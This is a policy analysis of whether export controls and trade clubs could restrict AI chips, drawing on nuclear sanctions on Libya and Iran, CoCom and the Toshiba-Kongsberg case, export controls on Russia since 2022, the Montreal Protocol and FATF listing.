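The UN imposed its sanctions on Libya over terrorism, and Libya was buying centrifuge technology while they were in force, so they did not prevent the nuclear programme or directly cause its end. The American sanctions are a more plausible cause of its end, because they kept American companies and equipment out of Libya's oil industry and were still in place in 2003.

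Libya opened talks just as the United States was invading Iraq, so it may have feared that it would be next. The seizure came seven months later, so it can't explain why the talks began. But it cut off supplies that Libya couldn't make itself, and it made the programme hard to conceal by giving the United States and Britain physical evidence that Libya was still buying centrifuges. Libya probably wanted a deal partly because of the sanctions, and the seizure probably helps to explain why the deal had to include the centrifuges.

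Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan pardoned him but put him under house arrest. Exposing the network stopped deliveries to its customers, which no fine on a single trader could have done. But the exposure came too late to affect Iran, which already had the designs and was learning to make its own parts. Investigators later found digital weapon designs on network members' computers, and nobody can be sure how many copies exist.

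### The programmes that never started

Sanctions may be more effective than the cases of Iran, North Korea and Libya suggest. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions since the late 1970s have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, though they have failed to halt programmes already under way.

From 1976, Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries that acquired certain nuclear technology. This made the threat of sanctions more credible, because it no longer depended entirely on a president's willingness to confront a friendly government. States that relied on American trade, aid or military support had a lot to lose, and most of them stayed away from nuclear weapons, so they never appear in lists of sanctions cases. The states that went ahead tended to have little left to lose, and sanctions failed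 against them. This is an example of the selection effect that makes imposed sanctions look weaker than threats.

According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, and abstaining correlates strongly with dependence on the United States. He says South Korea and Taiwan held back, even after starting programmes, because they didn't want to damage their ties with Washington. Taiwan is an imperfect example because, by Pape's account, it kept a secret plant running until 1988.

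Countries that depend on the United States often have American military protection, which gives them less reason to want a bomb. The spread of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could also explain part of the decline. The threat of sanctions was not always credible, either. The United States waived its sanctions on Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build a bomb. Still, scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF largely found the evidence on sanctions convincing.

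If Miller is right, the threat of losing American chips should work best on countries that depend on them and have not yet tolerated much smuggling or built undeclared data centres. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates seem much more vulnerable to this pressure than China or Russia. But against nuclear programmes, the United States could threaten to withdraw military and economic support as well as nuclear cooperation, so a threat involving chips alone would probably be weaker. A chip threat also comes too late to deter countries that already have frontier AI projects.

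### Where the comparison with chips holds

Centrifuges and AI chips both depend on specialised inputs. Advanced centrifuges need rotors made of carbon fibre or maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy. Governments can watch for purchases of these materials, as they can for orders of the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory needed to make AI chips.

Chips should be easier to control in this respect, since Belfield finds far fewer suppliers at many steps of chipmaking than for nuclear equipment. Iran learned to build the IR-1, a 1970s centrifuge design that can still produce material for a bomb, and installed thousands of them. No country has yet reproduced the whole supply chain for the best AI chips, and an old chip design would be much less useful, since a 1970s processor can't train a useful AI model.

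Both programmes also need large facilities to operate at scale, and inspectors can visit these if the host country allows it. Once inspectors lose access, they can quickly lose track of material, as they did with Iran's missing uranium.

### Where it breaks down

**Chips are mass-market goods.** Hardly anyone outside a government or a nuclear company has a reason to buy a uranium centrifuge, so almost any unexplained order is suspicious. Ordinary companies buy millions of AI chips, so smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates can go unnoticed in the overall market and still supply a frontier project.

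**Data centres have lawful uses.** Enrichment plants do too, since they make reactor fuel. But inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and there is little civilian need for uranium enriched to 60%. No comparable measurement shows what a chip has been used for, so inspectors would depend on the operator's records.

**Software can be copied.** Shipping most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 agreement left Iran with less, but a government that agreed to hand over a trained model could keep a copy on a few disks. It could also keep any improved training methods, much as Khan's customers kept his designs. Sanctions that end a forbidden AI project after the model has been trained may therefore achieve little, even if the government dismantles the entire data centre.

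AI projects also move much faster than nuclear programmes. Nearly nine years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the nuclear agreement. Even snapback, which the negotiators designed to be quick, took 30 days from notification to sanctions. A large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in that time.

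## What happened when coalitions withheld technology from the Soviet Union and Russia?

The sanctions on Iran and North Korea combined bans on nuclear technology with pressure on the whole economy. Western governments have twice tried something closer to a chip embargo, withholding particular technologies from a powerful rival for years. They did this to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War and have done it to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Both seem to have ended up with less technology than they wanted, but they still got much of what they needed for their weapons.

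### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was founded in 1949 and began work in 1950. Its members came to include Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty or charter, and a declassified CIA summary calls it a "gentleman's agreement". Members agreed on what to withhold, and each enforced the decision under its own laws.

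CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers. All decisions had to be unanimous, so any one government could stop an item from being added to the lists or removed from them.

A coalition member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask for an exception, which any other member could refuse. Members approved enough computer sales that *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, counts them separately. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

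This veto over other members' sales was CoCom's strongest power, and nothing like it exists for AI chips. When the United States opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, no ally had the right to veto them.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1980 the Soviet Union was looking for machines that could cut very smooth submarine propellers, which are quieter and harder to detect. The Christian Science Monitor reported that no CoCom member could legally sell it such machines. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, wanted the contract anyway. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls.

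Toshiba Machine sold four machines to a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case*. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller nine metres across. Japan's trade ministry was told that the machines were a simpler model, which CoCom allowed, for a civilian plant.

Timewell's *Export Control Violation Case Studies* gives the later dates:

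| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1984 | Software for the machines goes to the Soviet Union without a licence |
| December 1985 | A former employee of a trading house writes to the chair of CoCom |
| March 1986 | Japan's trade ministry finds no clear grounds for suspicion |
| December 1986 | The United States raises serious security concerns |
| April 1987 | The ministry files a criminal complaint, and police search for evidence |
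| May 1987 | The ministry bans Toshiba Machine from exporting to the communist bloc for a year |
| June 1987 | Prosecutors indict the company and two employees |
| July 1987 | The chairman and president of Toshiba resign |

An informant, rather than an inspection, exposed the sale, and the ministry's first inquiry cleared the company. By the time the ministry filed its complaint, the machine exports were too old to prosecute, so the complaint covered only the software. A Tokyo court later fined Toshiba Machine two million yen (about $16,000), less than a thousandth of the contract's value, and gave the two employees suspended sentences.

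Several bills in the US Congress proposed mandatory sanctions that could have cost the companies far more. President Reagan's administration opposed these sanctions. It blamed weak national export controls and called on allied governments to fix them (Reagan Library, 1987). In 1988, Congress nevertheless banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and, with some exceptions, barred the parent companies from US government contracts for the same period.

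Both governments also changed their laws. The National Academies explain that Japan had treated exporting as a fundamental right that the state should restrict as little as possible. Amendments in September 1987 gave the ministry clearer grounds to intervene, raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, and let the ministry ban a violator's exports for three years instead of one. Norway's parliament passed a comprehensive export control law that December.

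American pressure therefore persuaded two friendly governments to make a modest policy change, the kind of goal that sanctions achieve most often, but it didn't get the machines back. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed, because its submarines had begun to get quieter before they arrived.

The case was also part of a much larger trade. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many of the machines went to military plants. Companies in at least six CoCom member countries had thus helped to supply the Soviet Union.

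### Did the embargo hold back Soviet computing?

The Soviet Union fell well behind the West in computing. T-invariant, a Russian science publication, argues that the country missed every phase of the 20th century's revolution in information technology. In the late 1960s, the Soviet bloc decided to copy the IBM System/360, an American family of computers. The copies went into production around 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first models in 1965.

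It is much harder to say how much of this gap the embargo caused. T-invariant dates the lag to the 1950s, when the industry began, but CoCom began in 1950, so there was never a long period of open trade to compare with the embargo years.

*Cold War Computer Arms Race* says that the embargo put the Soviets at a disadvantage and that they bought and stole computer technology instead of creating it. A country that copies machines will always be behind, because it has to wait for someone else to build them first. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* describes a "massive and successful" Soviet programme to acquire Western technology. This effort also suggests that the embargo was an obstacle, since the programme would have been less necessary if Soviet factories could have ordered what they wanted.

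The Soviet lag in computing also had domestic causes. Soviet leaders only slowly began to see the value of computing in the late 1950s. Factory managers had little reason to risk missing their production targets by adopting unfamiliar equipment. Western Europe also fell behind the United States in the 1960s, even though it could buy American computers freely. Some of the Soviet lag would almost certainly have existed without an embargo.

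The embargo probably widened a gap that already had other causes. Its effect may have been greatest in manufacturing, because engineers can learn a chip's design from a stolen copy, but not how to mass-produce it with few defects. Likewise, a laboratory that smuggles in a B200 AI chip can take it apart, but that won't give it TSMC's production methods or ASML's machines.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement binds less

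CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then they wanted to give Russia better access to advanced technology, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* recounts. Russia, once the main target of the controls, became a founding member of the organisation that replaced CoCom in 1996.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its lists are politically but not legally binding, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, and members apply them through national law. CoCom wasn't based on a treaty either. The main difference is that Wassenaar members can't veto one another's sales or review them in advance, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. They also have no agreed target, so one member can sell to a country that another has refused to supply.

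Wassenaar still requires consensus to change its lists, which gives Russia a veto. SIPRI reports that Russia has blocked several additions. Russia has also obstructed new members, including Montenegro (The Geopost, *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025)). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Russia has tended to use the exchange of information to gather intelligence. If members shared the names of suspected chip smugglers, Russia, a likely customer, would learn which traders to avoid.

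Other governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits to the EU's control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). This gets around the Russian veto, but the lists can diverge because each government can change its own without consulting the others. China and Taiwan, both central to the trade in AI chips, don't belong to the arrangement.

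### The controls on Russia since 2022

The coalition that sanctioned Russia in 2022 worked outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues calculate in *Trade Sanctions* (2025) that export bans by 35 countries eventually covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The EU's bans covered about 60% of its pre-war exports to Russia, according to Lefebvre's *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* (2026).

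The United States extended its foreign direct product rule to Russia. Under this rule, it claims control over goods made abroad with American tools. It exempted countries that adopted similar controls, which gave allied governments a good reason to do so, since their companies would otherwise have had to follow American rules.

The coalition's list of "common high-priority" goods for Russian weapons covers 50 types in six tiers. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons but struggles to make. The other tiers include communications and navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools.

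Since March 2024, the EU has required exporters of these and some other sensitive goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most countries. It had already restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023.

### How much still reached Russia

Egorov and colleagues obtained Russian customs records of individual shipments through December 2023, which are unusually good data for a study of sanctions. The records list both the country that shipped the goods and the country that made them. The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, comparing how imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed after the invasion. This removes the effects of events that affected both groups equally. The model also accounts for shocks to particular countries and products, such as a wartime surge in demand for electronics.

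Russia's imports of the banned goods directly from the countries that had banned them fell by 55% (β = −0.80, converted to a percentage change as e^β − 1), while its imports of the same products from all countries fell by 27% (β = −0.31). Russia had therefore made up about half of the loss by buying through or from other countries.

Nearly all the replacement goods were made elsewhere and rerouted through the countries that shipped them. Russia's imports of sanctioned products from friendly countries, such as China and Turkey, more than doubled. About two-thirds of this increase came from goods made in the sanctioning countries, so the coalition was largely failing to control its own products.

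The shortfall hurt Russian companies. Those that had relied on imports that were later banned lost 14% of their revenue relative to other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. Firms that had worked on military contracts also declined.

These estimates cover about 6,000 product codes, many of them far less sensitive than chips. For the high-priority goods, *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) estimates that direct exports from the EU fell by 93%. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that Russia's total imports of these goods fell by more than half in value and stayed down for an extended period. They fell even though Russia's arms industry was expanding rapidly and needed more of these goods. But the tracker relies on the exports that other countries report, and some exporters have good reason to hide sales to Russia.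 By its own account, it systematically undercounts evasion.

Ito is more pessimistic about the wider set of sanctioned goods. EU exports of these goods to Russia fell by about $20 billion in 2022, and extra exports from China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea offset about half of that. In 2023 they offset almost all of the EU's reduction. However, Ito compares year-on-year changes in value, so the 2023 result doesn't mean that Russia had recovered everything it lost in 2022. Higher prices may also make the recovery look larger than it was.

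Ito finds only limited evidence that European goods reached Russia through third countries, but Egorov and colleagues find a great deal of rerouting. The Russian customs records are better evidence on this point because they list the country of origin. Ito had to infer rerouting from annual trade statistics, in which a small increase in EU exports to a country as large as China is easy to miss.

Some goods never reached the intermediary country. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, compared EU and British records of exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan with those countries' import records. About half of the abnormal increase in exports to the three countries in 2022 and 2023 never showed up as imports, presumably because the goods stayed in Russia, which trucks can cross on the way to Central Asia. After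 the EU restricted transit of dual-use goods, the missing trade in those goods declined somewhat relative to that in other goods.

This method attracted a lot of attention, but the total increase in exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries equalled only about 10% of the direct exports Russia had lost. Larger trading centres probably mattered more. Hong Kong, for example, became Russia's main source of the top-tier chips, though its monthly sales were far below what Russia had once bought from the Netherlands alone.

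The controls worked much less well for some other goods. Russia found new suppliers of bearings and optical parts in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its imports of these goods may hardly have fallen. Its imports of computer-controlled machine tools rose, as Chinese makers replaced Western ones.

### Price, quality and time

China now supplies about 75% of Russia's high-priority imports, up from 25 to 30% before the war, which lets it charge Russia more. A later edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) estimates that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much as China's other customers did for the same types of goods.

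Yet for most of the war, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50%. The two figures are compatible because they use different benchmarks. Suppose China sells a part for $10 to most customers and $40 to Russia, while the world average is $30. Russia then pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price.

The 300% figure may partly reflect differences in what Russia buys, since one customs category can include both cheap and expensive models. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. The wider premium over world prices also appears to have declined recently, for reasons that aren't yet clear.

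Some Western chips became much more expensive for Russia. A study cited by Atradius, a credit insurer, found that Russia paid prices 2.2 and 2.6 times as high in 2023 as in 2021 for parts from the American chipmakers Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, respectively. When prices rise this much, the number of chips that arrive falls by more than their total value does.

However, Egorov and colleagues found no relative increase in the value per kilogram of sanctioned goods. They suggest that Russian buyers may have switched to cheaper or lower-quality versions. If so, the sanctions harmed these buyers partly by leaving them with worse equipment, but nobody has measured this directly.

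Restrictions delayed Russia less than they seem to have delayed the Soviet Union. Imports from friendly countries began to rise within one or two months of a new sanction. High-priority imports collapsed in the spring of 2022, but supplies from China had recovered by late that year. Russia had also prepared by increasing its imports of top-tier chips from the Netherlands from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, shortly before the invasion.

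The best-documented effect of the restrictions is therefore a reduction in the quantity of imports. The next best-documented is higher prices, at least for goods from China. It is plausible but unproven that the restrictions also reduced quality. For many goods, they caused delays of months rather than years.

Export controls have not kept Western electronics out of Russian weapons. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find controlled parts from Western companies in them, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. These finds prove that some parts get through or that Russia had stockpiled them, but they don't show how many others never reached Russia.

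### When the United States threatened foreign banks

In December 2023 the United States authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle transactions for Russia's military industry. The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin's Boasts, US Sanctions Threat Cuts Vital Chinese Exports to Russia* (2024) reported that Chinese exports to Russia were nearly 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, after major Chinese banks began to restrict payments. By mid-2024, Chinese banks were returning about 80% of Russian payments in yuan, according to Russian state-controlled media quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets*.

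Traders tried paying Chinese suppliers through Kyrgyzstan. The suppliers asked no questions at first but later began to demand export declarations, according to CEPA's *The Slow Strangulation of Russia Sanctions*.

Trade fell much less than one might expect from the number of rejected payments. Russia's total imports fell by about 8% in the first eight months of 2024, according to Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński, in *Russia's weak spot*. Its imports from China fell by little more than 1% in the first half of the year. The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024) cites banking sources who said that payments in "priority areas" still went through smoothly, while small businesses and consumer goods companies had trouble. The threat may therefore have done the most damage to these companies' trade, which the coalition cared least about stopping.

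The effect on India was sharper. In 2023 India sold Russia roughly $1 million to $10 million a month of the electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras in one tier of the high-priority list. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about such transactions. Sales rose again to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

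The warning is the most likely explanation, since banks and traders may have needed a few weeks to react. But Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade at the time, so the warning may have caused only part of the fall.

Indian banks could give up this new business at little cost, and India had no strategic commitment to Russia's war. China's government, by contrast, wanted the trade to continue, and smaller Chinese banks with little exposure to the dollar could handle the payments. USCC's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* describes regional banks that process payments for sanctioned oil through several layers of separation.

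Pressure on banks should work best against purchases that depend on them. Chupilkin and colleagues found significantly less rerouting of goods that usually require trade finance, such as a bank's guarantee of payment. This is encouraging for a chip coalition, because a $300 million order of AI servers is harder to pay for without a bank than a box of components is. A state-backed buyer may be able to pay in advance, though.

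Threats also become less effective if the sender stops carrying them out. A later CEPA report finds that new American sanctions designations slowed to "an inconsistent trickle, at best".

### A few old chips or thousands of new ones

Russia's ability to keep building missiles doesn't prove that an embargo on AI chips would fail, because building missiles and building an AI cluster require very different purchases. Suppose one government wants to build 1,000 missiles a year, each containing 100 imported $20 chips, and another wants a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

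| | 1,000 missiles | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost at the normal price | $2 million | $340 million |
| Cost at four times the price | $8 million | $1.36 billion |
| Size of the shipment | One small van | 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes |
| Age of the chips | Often many years old | Recent models |
| Where to get them | Thousands of distributors and resellers | A few makers and their customers |

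The missiles need more chips, but the chips are cheap, small and common in ordinary electronics, so a trader can buy them in many places without attracting attention. Even a very high markup adds little to the price of a missile.

The missile programme can also survive a very effective embargo. Before the war, Russia bought about $240 million of top-tier chips a year from the Netherlands. If an embargo cut that by 93%, the remaining $17 million would still buy twice as many chips as all 1,000 missiles need, even at four times the normal price. The government would only have to supply the missile factories before other industries.

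An AI project can't protect itself in this way, because it accounts for most of the demand. If 93% of its chips failed to arrive, it would have 700 instead of 10,000. At their theoretical peak, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 10 days, while 700 would need about 143. The embargo would delay this run by more than four months but wouldn't prevent it. A run that needs 100,000 chips for months would become practically impossible.

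Judging by the scale of smuggling into China, no embargo on AI chips has come close to stopping 93%. Bulky goods can still escape detection. The four Toshiba machines together weighed more than five times as much as the servers in this example, and they reached the Soviet Union because the paperwork described a different model. AI servers are also easier to divide into small shipments than a machine two storeys high.

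The machine tools are also the closer precedent because a milling machine, like an AI cluster, keeps working for years after one successful purchase. A missile uses up its chips, so the government has to keep buying more. But AI chips become outdated much faster than milling machines, so a government that wants to stay near the frontier would have to evade the embargo again every few years.

The final difference is who can replace the coalition's goods. Russia could turn to China, a huge manufacturer that already made many of the products Russia needed. China has no such supplier of advanced AI chips outside the coalition, so it would have to rely on Huawei and its other domestic chipmakers for any chips it can't smuggle or rent.

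## Can trade restrictions on outsiders make them join and comply?

Western governments withheld technology from the Soviet Union and Russia to keep a rival weak. A group of countries can also withhold a good to attract new members. Members trade the good freely with one another but not with outsiders, and any country that accepts the rules can join. Economists call such a group a club. The Secure Chips Agreement proposed by Belfield would be a club for trading AI chips.

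### How a club makes joining pay

Most of the theory comes from research on environmental treaties. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does better by letting others make the cuts. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates that ten equal countries, each acting in its own interest, would set a carbon price one-tenth as high as the price that would be best for the group. Restraint in AI is similar, because a country that gives up large training runs bears the loss alone but shares the extra safety with everyone.

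A purely voluntary treaty doesn't solve this problem, because each member could still gain by leaving. In Nordhaus's simplest model, coalitions without penalties are stable only if they have two or three members.

*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) finds that a credible threat of trade sanctions may be enough to sustain full cooperation if the treaty has a minimum participation clause, which means it takes effect only once enough countries have joined. Without this clause, the first few members would cut off their own trade with most of the world, while outsiders would hardly be affected. In the model, no country ends up restricting trade because the threat is sufficient.

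Nordhaus puts numbers on the idea. His model divides the world into 15 regions, and club members charge the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. In one example, the club sets a carbon price of $25 a tonne, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding what to do:

| | Net benefit if it joins | Net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
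| No tariff | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% tariff | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

With no tariff, no region joins the club at any carbon price. At $25 a tonne, every region joins if the tariff is 2% or more, and at $50 a 5% tariff secures more than 90% of the possible gains. But at $100 even a 10% tariff doesn't bring in every region, because the cost of joining rises with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out stays the same. At medium tariffs, a club that aims for $100 achieves a lower average price than one that aims for $50. Bourany (2024) finds similarly, in a later model, that a wider club is possible only with a lower carbon tax.

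This trade-off would probably be worse for AI, because strict rules make membership more burdensome and also make the chips less valuable to members. A country has less reason to join a club to get chips if the club forbids using them for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nordhaus's result also depends on who pays for the penalty. The tariff makes joining about $52 billion more attractive to the United States, and roughly 70% of that comes from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Without this income, the country would still benefit from joining, but by only $7.4 billion. A chip ban brings in no such income and costs members sales, so they will always be tempted to make exceptions.

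Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate against such penalties, and he would change trade law to forbid retaliation. Other economists are less optimistic about the penalties. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) finds in numerical simulations that an embargo on free riders stabilises an agreement in some cases but is unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive in others. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns that the strongest trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

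A climate club that leaves out a few small emitters still gets most of the benefit, but an AI agreement could fail because of a single outsider with enough chips for a dangerous training run. A chip ban has an advantage over a tariff here because it makes that run harder even if the outsider never joins.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original trade rule, UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within one year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Members were also to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members.

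The rule was meant to give countries a reason to join and to discourage factories from moving to countries that hadn't. According to Duncan Brack, who has studied the treaty's trade provisions, negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more. Brack also describes an exemption for non-members that kept to the limits and submitted data to prove it. Taiwan, which could not join because it isn't a UN member, cut its use of the chemicals anyway to protect its trade. An AI treaty would need a similar exemption, since Taiwan makes nearly all the best chips and would probably be unable to sign.

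The treaty's members could also tighten its rules without starting again. Each time they added a group of chemicals, they added an import ban for it. Members that failed to ratify the 1990 amendment would count as non-members for the chemicals it added, according to a note from the early 1990s by the Global Atmosphere Division, a government office that dealt with the treaty. An AI agreement could likewise treat a member that rejected a new limit on chips or training runs as a non-member for that limit.

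By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, and every UN member has since joined. Two other explanations for this wide membership are at least as good as the trade ban.

One is that substitutes for CFCs became available. DuPont, the largest maker, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. Rich countries with such companies had little to lose by joining. No comparable substitute exists for a large training run.

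The other explanation is that developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol because they were offered money. China and India, which could make the chemicals themselves, stayed out in 1987. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade bans were starting at about the same time, so we can't fully separate the two causes by timing, but a ban on supplies is a weak threat against a country that can make its own. The planned ban on products containing the chemicals may have worried China more, because it exported manufactured goods.

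The trade ban probably mattered most to smaller countries that imported the chemicals or sold goods containing them. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) finds that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. This fits the theory that countries join to protect their trade, although governments that open their markets may simply be quicker to sign treaties of all kinds.

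The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, noted in a 1997 study that the Montreal Protocol was the first environmental agreement to use trade measures in such a comprehensive package, which also included funding and a compliance procedure. The procedure was fairly gentle. Under UNEP's *Article 4A*, a member that can't stop making a chemical for its own use by the deadline has to stop exporting used and recycled supplies of it. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline for CFCs, the other members restricted its exports but also supported aid. Donors paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. It is encouraging that a club dealt with a powerful member that broke the rules, but Russia admitted the problem, needed the money and had no strategic reason to keep making CFCs.

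### A large outsider can get a side deal

Shepherd (2014) points out in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* that the wildlife convention CITES and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members. The CITES standing committee can penalise members too, by recommending that the others suspend wildlife trade with a country that lacks adequate laws until it adopts them.

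Exceptions can weaken the pressure that trade restrictions put on outsiders to join. The Basel Convention generally bans trade in hazardous waste between members and non-members but allows it under separate agreements. The United States has several such agreements and has never ratified the convention. A chip club would face the same problem if a large customer could negotiate its own supply, as the United Arab Emirates has partly done with the United States.

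### The grey list and the black list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts pressure on countries without banning any trade. Its 40 members set standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, and experts from other countries assess how well each country meets them. Countries outside FATF are assessed too, mostly as members of nine regional bodies.

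FATF reviews a country if its assessment is bad enough. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* lists the criteria, one of which is a low rating for effectiveness on at least six of 11 outcomes. Members can also nominate a country because of a specific risk. After a poor assessment, the country normally has a year to improve. If it doesn't make enough progress, FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. To get off the list, the country must complete all or nearly all of the plan and pass an on-site visit.

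The "black list" is for countries with more serious deficiencies. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), it consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. For Myanmar, it asks only for extra checks on transactions, but says it will consider countermeasures if the country makes no further progress by February 2027.

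Grey-listing doesn't oblige foreign banks to do anything, but many cut back business with listed countries because extra checks are expensive and mistakes can lead to fines. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average when FATF grey-lists a country (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5%). The estimate is based on quarterly data from 81 countries between 2000 and 2017.

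A newer paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a GDP of $400 billion a year, this would be $1.3 to $2.6 billion a quarter, against $7.6 billion on the earlier estimate. Part of the difference arises because Lagarda and Verastegui try to exclude whatever banks did before the announcement. The earlier estimate also rests on few cases, as only 28 of the 81 countries had been on the list, and it ranges from 4.8 to 8.2% depending on how many months around the listing the researchers count.

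Even the smaller figure is large for a penalty that costs FATF's members almost nothing. The effect is concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that are more open to trade and foreign capital. This is consistent with the fact that Iran and North Korea, which are less open, have remained on the black list for years.

### Reform on paper

By October 2024, FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. That 76% success rate is far above the usual figures for sanctions. But FATF itself judges whether the reforms are sufficient, and its approval doesn't prove that criminals in those countries launder less money.

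Côte d'Ivoire's case shows what satisfying FATF involves. FATF put the country on its grey list in October 2024, found in June 2026 that it had substantially completed its plan, and removed it in October 2026 after a visit. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that the country had strengthened bank supervision and increased money-laundering investigations and prosecutions. Prosecutions are better evidence of compliance than new laws, though a government can also increase them just to satisfy inspectors.

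Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. They say their own results don't show whether listing reduces crime. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). Many of these governments may lack the staff and money to do better, however strong the pressure.

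The same could happen with chips. A country could pass an export control law and publish a register of data centres but have nobody to inspect them.

### Is the list fair?

Critics have long complained that FATF is hard on poor countries and easy on powerful ones. In 2024, FATF partly accepted the first complaint. Under its new criteria, it won't normally prioritise the least developed countries for review unless they pose a significant risk, and those it does review can have two years to improve instead of one. FATF (2024) expects these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round.

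Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British security think tank, wanted FATF to go further and hold the financial centres that handle illicit money to higher standards, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). FATF does list some richer places. Monaco and Bulgaria were on the grey list until October 2026, and Kuwait joined it in February 2026.

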